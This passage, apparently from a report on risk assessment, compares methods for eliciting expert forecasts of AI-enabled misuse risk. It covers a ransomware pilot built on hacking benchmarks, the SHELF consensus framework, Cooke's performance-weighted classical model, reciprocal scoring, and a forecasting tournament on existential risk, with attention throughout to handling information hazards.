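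The human panel expected AI to increase the risk from ransomware against small businesses much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. A minority of very high values also pulled the mean of the human estimates above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no such limit.

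Another possible reason is that the experts at the workshop were discussing questions that hacking puzzles provide no evidence about. Some argued that people are kept out of the ransomware business by the need to win the trust of established criminals and be a credible threat to victims, rather than by technical difficulty. Others thought that new groups could manage without such ties. The experts agreed that AI could save attackers a lot of time, but were unsure whether groups would use that time for more attacks, which might attract attention.

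Barrett and colleagues also checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's intervals and the distance of the best estimates from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's intervals always widened as the estimates moved further from the average, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. An expert who disagrees with the group may be right, so this does not prove overconfidence.

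Some individual answers were odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. The expert may have been taking a shortcut, or may have concluded after consideration that the benchmark had no bearing on that factor. The written reasons are the only way to tell which.

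Barrett and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures so that other specialists could see which ones they disagreed with.

### What a public test task discloses

Organisers can use a public puzzle instead of describing a dangerous capability directly. Experts can study the puzzle and judge what else a system that solved it would be able to do. Attackers learn little from the question because the puzzle was already public.

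This let Murray and colleagues run the pilot almost entirely in the open. Participants from companies, research institutes and government bodies all received the same notes, and nobody needed vetting. They published the notes, the names of participants who agreed to be named, and every estimate in the analysis, with the expert's written reasons but not the expert's name. Outsiders need these individual estimates to see that no expert gave an answer close to the 58% average.

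A public puzzle makes the description of the AI system safe, but the list of attack steps, the experts' reasons and the results can still help an attacker. Some experts in the pilot wrote about which kinds of defence a model would or would not help to defeat. Barrett and colleagues reported which tactics gain most from AI so that defenders could set priorities, but attackers can read the same list. They probably learn little from it, because the tactics are broad and come from a public catalogue. A ranking of narrower steps would be a more serious example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

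Working this openly on biological weapons would be harder. Security specialists have long published hacking puzzles for training and competitions, but a realistic laboratory problem involving a dangerous pathogen could itself be an information hazard. Organisers could name a test and a score without showing the questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it asked about models that match a top team of virologists. However, experts who cannot see the questions have to trust that the score is meaningful. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they expect their method to work for biological risks, but they had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

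### Whether the puzzles are good evidence

A puzzle is safe to publish partly because someone built it as an exercise, which also makes it weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. Group B raised this objection in the pilot, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda raised it in a 2025 paper, *LLM cyber evaluations don't capture real-world risk*. Both researchers took part in the pilot, and Swanda co-authored the December study.

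Ranking tasks by difficulty creates another problem, because the experts have to assume that a system which can solve one task can also solve all the easier ones, and real systems don't always do so. The December study also used BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws for which outside researchers had earned rewards. Barrett and colleagues ranked 47 of its tasks by difficulty, with the help of a language model. The best AI system they knew of had solved five, those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

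To place that system on the scale, they added up the positions of the five tasks it had solved, which gives 113. Positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those and three much harder ones, so an expert who relies on this summary is judging a system with different abilities from the one tested.

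Asking experts about only a few tasks adds another error. Barrett and colleagues used overall score to place Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, at about the level of a 45-minute Cybench puzzle. The human experts had not given estimates for that level, so the researchers used the experts' answers for an 11-minute puzzle. If risk rises with the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve, this makes the human panel's estimate for AI at that time too low.

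SaferAI's researchers accept much of the objection. After the pilot, Murray and colleagues wrote that building more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and called for tests closer to real attacks, especially uplift studies. They also argued that the pilot had been useful because it exposed the dispute. The biggest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter, and more testing of AI systems would not remove it.

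Barrett and colleagues defend using benchmarks on practical grounds, although no data directly link benchmark scores to success in real attacks. Uplift studies are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a defence company. They also measure only the AI systems that exist at the time, whereas experts can use benchmarks to make conditional forecasts about future systems.

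These are good reasons to use benchmarks when nothing better is available, but they do not show that the resulting estimates are accurate. Experts must still judge how solving a puzzle translates into succeeding in an attack, which is the hardest step and the one on which the pilot's two groups disagreed. A larger panel would show how common each view is, but a controlled trial of the malware step could help show which is right. If attackers succeeded 25% of the time without AI and 33% of the time with a model that can solve the four-hour puzzle, group B would have been right. A success rate of 58% with the model would favour group A.

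In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they hope to register predictions before uplift studies begin. They also describe a prediction that firms tracking cybercrime could check against records of real attacks. One of their models implies that the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group would rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, enough for those firms to notice. But AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI capability.

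## The Sheffield framework: a small group agrees on one distribution

In SaferAI's pilot, the experts' final answers for the hardest puzzle averaged 58%, a figure none of them had given. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) asks of any result produced by a formula, "Whose probability distribution is this?" Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, when both were statisticians at the University of Sheffield. In SHELF, a few experts meet, discuss the evidence and agree on one distribution, which represents the beliefs of a rational impartial observer who has listened to them. Statisticians call this behavioural aggregation, as opposed to mathematical aggregation, which combines separate answers by formula.

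### From the dossier to the agreed curve

SHELF is a package of templates, guidance and software. John Paul Gosling outlined its steps in a 2018 book chapter. Before the meeting, the organisers gather the most relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts read a draft and send in anything missing. Having the dossier in front of them makes the experts less likely to rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, which is often the newest or their own.

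O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts. He would not invite anyone who tends to defer to another member, and he would ask a senior expert with fixed opinions to submit them in writing.

Training includes a practice question. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes one in which four analysts estimated the road distance between two football grounds, Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford. The analysts at first struggled to understand what the organisers wanted when they asked for quartiles.

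The experts also have to agree on what they are estimating. *Update and review of control options for Campylobacter in broilers*, a European food safety assessment, used more than 60 words to state one question about infections from chicken meat. The wording specified which farms, which chickens and which human cases counted, and what to compare them with.

Each expert then answers privately, starting with the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside that range. An expert who would believe the report, rather than suspect a mistake, should widen the range. Once everyone has finished, the software fits a curve to each expert's answers and the facilitator shows all the curves to the group.

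The experts explain why they differ, citing the dossier where they can. The facilitator encourages quieter members to speak, stops people from repeating themselves, and tries to judge the strength of an argument separately from the number of people who make it.

In the last stage, the group decides what the rational impartial observer would believe. According to *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, another European assessment, this is "not an average or compromise between the individual judgements". The observer would see some merit in every opinion but give more weight to the better arguments. The experts can keep their own opinions, which makes agreement easier. O'Hagan reports that his panels have always agreed on the observer's distribution, but agreement does not show that the distributions were accurate.

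### Quartiles, tertiles and chips

SHELF offers three ways of making the private judgements:

- With quartiles, the expert first gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. The expert then splits each half into two equally likely parts.
- With tertiles, the expert gives a median and two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts.
- With chips and bins, also called the roulette method, the expert divides the range into about ten equal bins and spreads counters over them. Three chips in one bin and one in the next mean that the first is three times as likely to hold the true value.

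Experts find the chips easy to use but tend to spread them too evenly or arrange them into a pleasing shape, so SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles.

None of the three asks for a 95% interval, because people do not distinguish well between "very likely" and "almost certain". O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi driver should allow for a trip to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident would be enough, and others a time they were "almost sure" would be enough. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes.

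O'Hagan recommends changing the method for the group's judgements. The facilitator picks three values and asks the experts what probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each one. If the facilitator asked for a median again, the experts might just bargain over the medians they had already written down.

### Fitting a curve

Suppose a panel is judging how often attackers who attempt a certain step would succeed, and agrees on a median of 4% with quartiles of 2% and 8%. Each figure is double the one before, so the three are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, therefore passes through all three. On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 2.44 times as far above the median as the upper quartile does. Going up to the upper quartile doubles the value, so:

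95th percentile = 4% × 2^2.44 ≈ 22%

The fit is rarely exact, because most of the curves on offer have two adjustable numbers and the panel has given three. The software then uses least squares. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a curve puts below *x*, it looks for the curve that makes this sum smallest:

(*F*(2%) − 0.25)² + (*F*(4%) − 0.5)² + (*F*(8%) − 0.75)²

The facilitator next shows the panel what the curve implies, which here is a one in 20 chance that the attackers' success rate is above 22% and the same chance that it is below 0.7%. Dstl has the experts explain why the true value is unlikely to be as extreme as either figure. If they find 22% absurd, they can change their quartiles or choose another curve.

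A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, and this one gives a probability of slightly under 1 in 1,000 to a success rate above 100%. A beta distribution may suit a probability better because it runs only from 0 to 1. The least-squares beta curve for the same judgements has quartiles of about 1.9%, 4.2% and 7.7%, close to the panel's. But its 95th percentile is only about 15%, and its mean is 5.5%, compared with 6.8% for the lognormal. A risk model that multiplied this factor by the number of attempts would therefore predict almost a quarter more successful attacks with the lognormal than with the beta.

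The panel's three judgements provide little evidence about which tail is right. Facilitators using SHELF avoid asking for extreme values because people judge them badly, so the choice of curve determines those values. O'Hagan acknowledges in *Consulting* that tails are a particular difficulty in risk assessment, where extreme events matter most. A panel on weapons should see both curves and say which tail it finds more believable.

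### Forecasting untreatable infections

Dstl suggests using the method for military judgements, but its published trial is the one about football grounds. *A Risk Assessment of Antibiotic Pan-Drug-Resistance in the UK* (Carter, Charlett and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller public example, from health protection. It describes a SHELF exercise that Public Health England and its partners ran in early 2014. The exercise concerned the chance that Gram-negative bacteria (a large class that includes *E. coli*) resistant to every routinely available antibiotic would become widespread within five years.

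The panel came from universities, the National Health Service, Public Health England and the Department of Health. Its members knew about resistance, epidemiology, microbiology, pharmacy and patient safety. They first devised the scenario and then judged 11 quantities, including these:

- the probability that such bacteria "will emerge in or enter the UK within the next five years"
- the proportion of resistance patterns that persist once they appear
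- the proportion of established patterns that become widespread, which meant reaching at least 25% of samples in some year

For proportions, each member placed ten chips in ten bins covering 0 to 100%. The organisers pooled the members' distributions, and the panel discussed the result until it agreed on one curve. The panel judged that the bacteria had already emerged, so it set the first probability at 100%. Its curve for persistence had a mean of 75%, and its curve for spread had a mean of 46%. Together these imply a probability of about 34%.

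Carter and colleagues then combined the curves with surveillance records. Updating a beta distribution means adding one to its parameter α for each case in which the event happened and one to its parameter β for each case in which it did not. The panel's curve for persistence had α = 2.96 and β = 0.99. Of four new kinds of resistance in the records, one had persisted, so α rose to 3.96 and β to 3.99, and the mean fell from 75% to 50%. The panel's agreed opinion thus counted for about as much as four observations. For spread, 14 of the 35 cases in the records had become widespread, and the mean fell from 46% to 40%.

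The final five-year estimate was 19%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 37%. Carter and colleagues also put the 20-year risk at around 80%, about four times as high, but compounding their annual rate of 4% over 20 years gives about 56%.

This panel's estimates could be corrected using records, which a panel judging AI-enabled attacks would lack. Its bins would also be too wide for most questions about misuse. An expert who believes a step succeeds 1% of the time and one who believes 9% would both put their chips in the first bin. Organisers can avoid this by dividing only the plausible range into bins, as SHELF's guidance suggests.

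### Agreement compared with averaging

It is hard to test whether agreement produces more accurate distributions than a formula, and nobody has run a proper experiment. O'Hagan explains that one would have to assign many genuine experts at random to different protocols and repeat this for many quantities whose true values later became known. Dstl prefers agreement, but partly on advice from the University of Sheffield, where the method began.

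Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report a small direct test in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. They asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions about its rates and diagnosis, and already knew the answers. The specialists first answered alone, then met and used SHELF to agree on one distribution for each question. The researchers compared the agreed distributions with an equal-weight average of the individual ones and with Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

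| Source of the curves | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest expert | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |
| Best expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The last two scores are better when a curve is high at the true answer. SHELF did best on both, while Cooke's model had the most accurate medians. The weakest expert's answers differed noticeably from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, but moved closer to them in the meeting. On two other questions, every expert had guessed too high, and the group did better after reconsidering the period in the question.

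These gains came partly from understanding the questions better. The specialists had first answered alone, without a facilitator, and later said that the explanations at the meeting had helped. Discussing the questions and then averaging the answers, as in IDEA, might have achieved much of the same improvement. Three experts and ten questions are also too few to settle the matter.

SHELF's curves were mostly narrower than the others, which may mean that the experts had learned from each other or that agreeing had made them overconfident. O'Hagan advises facilitators to compare the group's curve with the experts' private ones. If the group's curve shows much less uncertainty and nothing in the discussion explains why, the discussion may have made the group overconfident.

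Meetings also let senior members dominate, which a Delphi guards against by keeping participants anonymous. SHELF relies instead on choosing carefully whom to invite and on a firm facilitator. Williams and colleagues found no sign that one person had dominated, but their group had only three members, so this is weak evidence.

Remote answers are also easier to arrange, since nobody has to find a day when everyone is free. At O'Hagan's workshop for the UK Department of Health in July 2014, participants spent the morning on training and evidence and produced three distributions that day. SaferAI's ransomware model needed up to 50 estimates, and a SHELF panel producing six a day would need more than eight days for 50. Organisers can shorten the list by varying each factor in the model and keeping only those that materially change the result.

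When a formula combines the experts' judgments, outsiders can recalculate the result. SHELF produces an account of the arguments, without names, and readers have to trust that it is complete. At the 2014 workshop, five experts judged how illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They agreed on a 20% probability that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%, although only one had privately put the probability below 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for keeping the figure, but the record does not include those reasons.

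A single agreed curve can also hide a disagreement like the one between SaferAI's two groups over whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks. The "extension" method in version 4 of SHELF could preserve it. The panel would give one curve for an attacker's success if the puzzles resemble real attacks, another if they don't, and a probability for each case. The combined curve could then have two peaks.

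### Using the method with restricted detail

SHELF suits work with restricted detail in some ways. The experts can do all their work in one room, and the organisers can publish the agreed distribution without the arguments behind it. A wider panel that works only from publishable material could then use that distribution.

The dossier is the greatest danger because it gathers the best evidence on a dangerous step into one easy-to-use document, removing the protection of leaving that evidence scattered. SHELF's usual practice of sending out drafts and asking for additions would also put copies in several inboxes. The experts could instead read numbered copies in the room and add their evidence there, though this would make the meeting longer. The written record needs the same protection as the dossier because it cites the dossier's evidence to explain the judgements.

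Organisers also need to consider whether the software requires a network connection. Carter and colleagues collected judgements with an online tool, and Williams and colleagues hosted theirs on the internet. SHELF's software also runs in R, a free statistics program, so a panel can use it on a computer with no network connection.

The facilitator hears everything, so the facilitator and anyone who takes notes or compiles the dossier must pass the same checks as the experts. People with both clearance and experience of elicitation are probably scarce. According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully can run a competent session, which would allow organisers to train somebody who already has clearance. But O'Hagan considers the facilitator's skill as important as the experts' knowledge. A weak facilitator would be especially harmful here because members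 of a small cleared community may well know or work for one another. If one of them dominated the session, few outsiders could read the record and notice.

Even the agreed curves may need protection if there is one for each step of an attack. The organisers could combine the curves on the same isolated computer and release only the result. Outsiders would not see the evidence behind the rational impartial observer's opinion, so they would have to take it on trust unless a cleared reviewer who took no part in the meeting checked the record for them.

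## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts rather than asking readers to trust a panel's discussion. In his classical model, first published with Max Mendel and Wim Thijs in 1988, each expert separately answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the decision depends on. The seed questions come from the same field and have answers the organisers can check. Experts who do better on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions.

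Experts' ratings of each other are a poor basis for weighting them, though they would be quicker to collect. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of their colleagues matched years of experience and publication records but not performance.

### The calibration score

For each question, an expert gives their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true answer. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities *p* = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many seed questions will fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions.

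Let *N* be the number of seeds and *s* the observed share of answers in each interval. The model measures the gap between *s* and *p* with a quantity called relative information:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

*I*(*s*, *p*) is zero when the shares match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how large such a gap becomes by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value of 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*).

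Suppose the answers to ten seeds fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four intervals. Then:

*I* = 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.5545 − 0.2433 = 0.3112

Multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 6.22. A chi-square variable exceeds 6.22 with probability of about 0.10, so a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten.

The score falls steeply as more answers land outside the expert's 90% intervals. A split of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002. The best possible split with ten seeds is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83 rather than 1 because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer interval.

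Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into small differences in score. They compare two experts who gave the same outer values for ten seeds. One scored 0.83, while the other, whose median was exactly right on four seeds, scored 0.39 because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. But the weighting formula uses the exact scores, so the second expert would get roughly half the weight of the first if they were equally informative.

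### The information score and the cut-off

An expert could be well calibrated and still give intervals too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards experts for concentrating their probability. For each question, the organisers take the range that covers every expert's answers, and the true value if they know it, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this range that lies in an expert's interval *k*, then:

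information = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ)

On a range from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The answers 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although they are spread three times as widely as 40, 50 and 60, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When answers span a range such as one in a million to one in ten, Hanea and Nane advise measuring the range on a logarithmic scale.

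Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The software tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keeps the one that gives the best combined result on the seed questions. It then uses the weights to average the experts' whole distributions. A common variant recalculates the weights for each question, so that an expert who gives a wide interval on an unfamiliar subject counts for less on that question.

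Calibration dominates the product because, within a study, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Colson and Cooke describe a study by Rothlisberger and colleagues of the damage done to the American Great Lakes by species carried by ships. Nine experts answered 13 seeds and 41 target questions. The seeds covered matters such as fish catches in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about 0.000000002, and the expert with the lowest score had given the most informative answers.

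Only two of the nine experts received any weight, 65% and 35%. Their weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine. The two combinations had similar medians, but the equal-weight 90% intervals were 34% wider on average.

### How the experts and the weights have performed

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. They treated each of the 320 experts as a statistical hypothesis and rejected the 233 whose calibration scores were 0.05 or less. About a third of all the experts scored below 0.0001. With ten seed questions, an expert can pass this test with four answers outside their 90% intervals, but not with five. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of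 whom failed.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, also tested whether the weights help on seeds not used to calculate them. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seeds, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten seeds has 45 such splits, each leaving two seeds for the test.

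| Comparison with equal weights | Studies in which performance weights did better |
|---|---|
| Calibration, same seeds | 26 of 33 |
| Information, same seeds | 32 of 33 |
| Calibration × information, same seeds | 31 of 33 |
| Calibration × information, held-back seeds | 26 of 33 |
| Calibration × information, held-back seeds, updated collection | 42 of 49 |

On the held-back seeds, performance weights' advantage came from narrower intervals. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 in the updated collection, against 0.43 for performance weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss for narrower intervals, since doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of a 90% interval. A government worried about the worst case might disagree, because too narrow an interval could exclude it.

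The weights also improved the central estimates, but most of the headline improvement came from averaging the experts' whole distributions, which needs no seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues averaged only the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median and 1.46 times that of the median obtained by averaging whole distributions with equal weights. The equal-weight median's typical error was therefore about 1.13 times that of the performance-weighted median.

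In one example, from a panel on foodborne disease at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200.

### The dispute over cross-validation and few seeds

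Early supporters of the model judged it on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and by the same product of scores. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that both choices may favour the model. Testing on held-back seeds addresses only the reuse of questions. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani partly addressed the reuse of the score by measuring the distance between the combined median and the true value. The performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back seeds. Those predictions came from re-splitting only 62 studies, so they are far from 75 million independent tests.

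In 2008, Robert Clemen tested performance weights on seed questions that had not been used to calculate them, removing one question at a time and recalculating the weights from the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke replied that removing one seed biases the test against performance weights, and illustrated the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, their records are equally good, so a combination weighted by those records gives tails 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times as good as the second's, which lowers the combination's probability for the removed tail to 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the probability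 for heads to 32%. Removing and predicting each of the ten tosses in turn cuts the combination's likelihood score to about 1% of its score when the weights use all ten.

The example shows a bias, but it also supports the critics, because a single observation changed the weights a lot. Real studies have the same problem. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method rather than any particular set of weights.

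Using few seeds also makes the calibration score less reliable. Hanea and Nane found by simulation that the chi-square curve fits poorly with ten seeds and well with 100, but no panel would agree to answer that many. They recommend at least 15 seeds for up to 35 target questions, compared with Cooke's original eight to ten. Williams and colleagues point out that each additional seed takes up the experts' time.

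Another objection is that experts' scores could differ because of luck or tiredness on the day. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each panel's answers to each seed question and reassigned them at random among imaginary experts, creating 1,000 shuffled panels for every real one. If only luck explained the differences, the real panels would resemble the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

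*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) notes that the calibration score assumes independent seeds, so one shared surprise can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. Suppose four of ten seeds concern ransomware in the same quarter, and a police operation pushes all four answers below the expert's 5% values. If the other six answers are split evenly between the two middle intervals, the expert scores about 0.008.

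### A study of biological agents

The classical model has a long record with hazardous subjects. The European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it for nuclear safety in the 1990s, and it informed decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, also lists a 2012 paper on information security risks.

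The study closest to AI-enabled misuse in Colson and Cooke's collection has the label "Biol_Agent". Twelve experts answered 12 seeds, with these results:

| | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Performance weights, recalculated for each question | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

When 80% of the seeds were used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combination had a product on the held-back seeds about twice that of the equal-weighted combination. Colson and Cooke chose this study as an example of good performance on held-back seeds. In a contrasting example from San Diego, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting on the held-back seeds whatever share of the seeds set the weights, even though it had looked better on the full set.

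Their article gives the biological panel's scores but not its questions or its answers about risk. Organisers of a sensitive study could do the same, providing evidence of the panel's quality without disclosing what it discussed. But the value of the scores depends on how closely the seed questions resembled the target questions, which readers cannot judge without seeing the seed questions.

Publishing the combined answer can also reveal one expert's views. In 13 of the 33 studies, a single expert received all the weight, so the combined distribution was that person's own. If colleagues can guess who scored best, they will know what that expert thinks. Because the experts answer alone, nobody would correct that expert's mistake on a target question.

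### Writing seed questions that carry no hazard

Seed questions must test the experts' own field. According to Colson and Cooke, specialists do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their performance on these questions does not predict their performance in their own field. Forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subsets of published data are better sources of seed questions.

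Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the target field whose answers will appear soon after the elicitation. If the field has no data, they accept seed questions from a neighbouring one. For a new combination of parasite and oyster species, for example, organisers asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

Organisers of a study of misuse could draw on several harmless sources:

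- **Incident counts.** They could ask how many ransomware attacks on hospitals a national cyber agency will record next quarter. Past counts also work if the organisers break them down in a way that nobody would remember.
- **Unpublished results of benign trials.** Researchers who have measured how much AI helps novices with a harmless laboratory task could share the results before publication.
- **Screening statistics.** Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. Organisers could ask what share of orders one company flagged last year, and how many of those proved legitimate. They should not ask how many dangerous test orders went unnoticed, because the answer would tell attackers their chances.

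The *Salmonella* question is a good model because it tests knowledge of a pathogen but would not help an attacker. Even harmless seed questions can reveal information as a set, though. Twelve questions about one pathogen would suggest that the organisers consider it a serious threat, which is an attention hazard. Seeds closer to the target questions test the experts better but also reveal more. Hanea and Nane want organisers to publish every question, but a panel on weapons would have to review the full list first.

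If the answers to the seed questions already exist, a facilitator must be present while the experts respond, so that they cannot look the answers up. Organisers also need one or two specialists to help write the seed questions, and those specialists cannot then join the panel, which is a real drawback in a field where few experts could pass a security check.

The seed questions should also have the same form as the target questions. Rare events fit the model badly, because an expert who expects no successful attacks next year would give a median of zero and could not give a lower 5% value. Asking how many of 10,000 attempts would succeed makes it easier to give a lower value, and organisers can use the same form for seed questions about success rates in harmless trials.

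### Does skill on the seeds carry over?

The model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Researchers have rarely been able to check this directly, since they later observed the true answers to target questions in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006 and none of the next 33. Cross-validation and the shuffling test show that skill carries over from one seed question to another, which is weaker evidence for the assumption.

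Some evidence suggests that the seeds measure real expertise. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institute scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, for both calibration and information. But Hanea and Nane warn that skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

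For misuse, the usefulness of seed questions depends on which factor the experts are estimating. A panel that accurately estimates success rates in harmless laboratory trials may also accurately estimate how often attackers would complete a similar step. But the number of people who will try depends on human intentions, and Colson and Cooke note that there may be no predictive expertise for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. For that number, seed questions about laboratory work would give weight to the wrong people, or to people who know no more than anyone else. Organisers who split the risk into factors could use separate seed questions and weights for the technical and human factors.

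### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Other methods compare experts' answers with each other instead of with the truth. In reciprocal scoring, organisers set up two separate groups and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median. If a forecaster believes the other group is careful and well informed, the best prediction of its median is usually the forecaster's honest estimate.

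*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) tested its method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters rewarded by this method were about as accurate as those rewarded with an ordinary scoring rule. This suggests the method encourages effort, but it does not show that two groups who agree about a catastrophe are right.

Peer prediction is a wider family of methods that score an answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers. Across many questions, answers from experts who know the same facts should be related, while guesses should be unrelated. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2021) used such scores to decide whose forecasts to give more weight. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than those from a range of existing methods. The researchers could check this only because the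 questions had resolved. Experts' answers would also agree if they shared the same mistake.

Both methods work less well when some experts hold restricted detail. Suppose an expert has seen evidence that puts the risk at 5%, but knows that the other group has not seen it and will probably say 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards the expert for answering 1%, so the estimate does not reflect the evidence that made the expert worth consulting. Organisers can reduce this problem by matching experts only with others who have seen the same material, if there are enough of them to form two groups.

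## The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of biological risk

Karger and Tetlock, who helped test reciprocal scoring, also worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 169 people to estimate the chance of disasters that would kill a large part of humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 experts in biological risk.

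The organisers wanted participants to debate their forecasts. Each participant first forecast alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. Teams then discussed the forecasts and compiled a shared page on each question, with the strongest argument for the team's median and arguments for higher and lower answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts.

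The best argument for a high forecast of risk from engineered pathogens could explain how to kill a great many people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which set out plans for forecasting tournaments of this kind, called information hazards the "toughest obstacle". The paper argued that running a contest about which pathogens someone could modify to do the most harm would be reckless, though intelligence agencies might consider holding one in secret. Its working rule was to slow down when leading scientists give warnings, as they were then doing about engineered pandemics, and otherwise to go ahead.

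### The questions nobody debated

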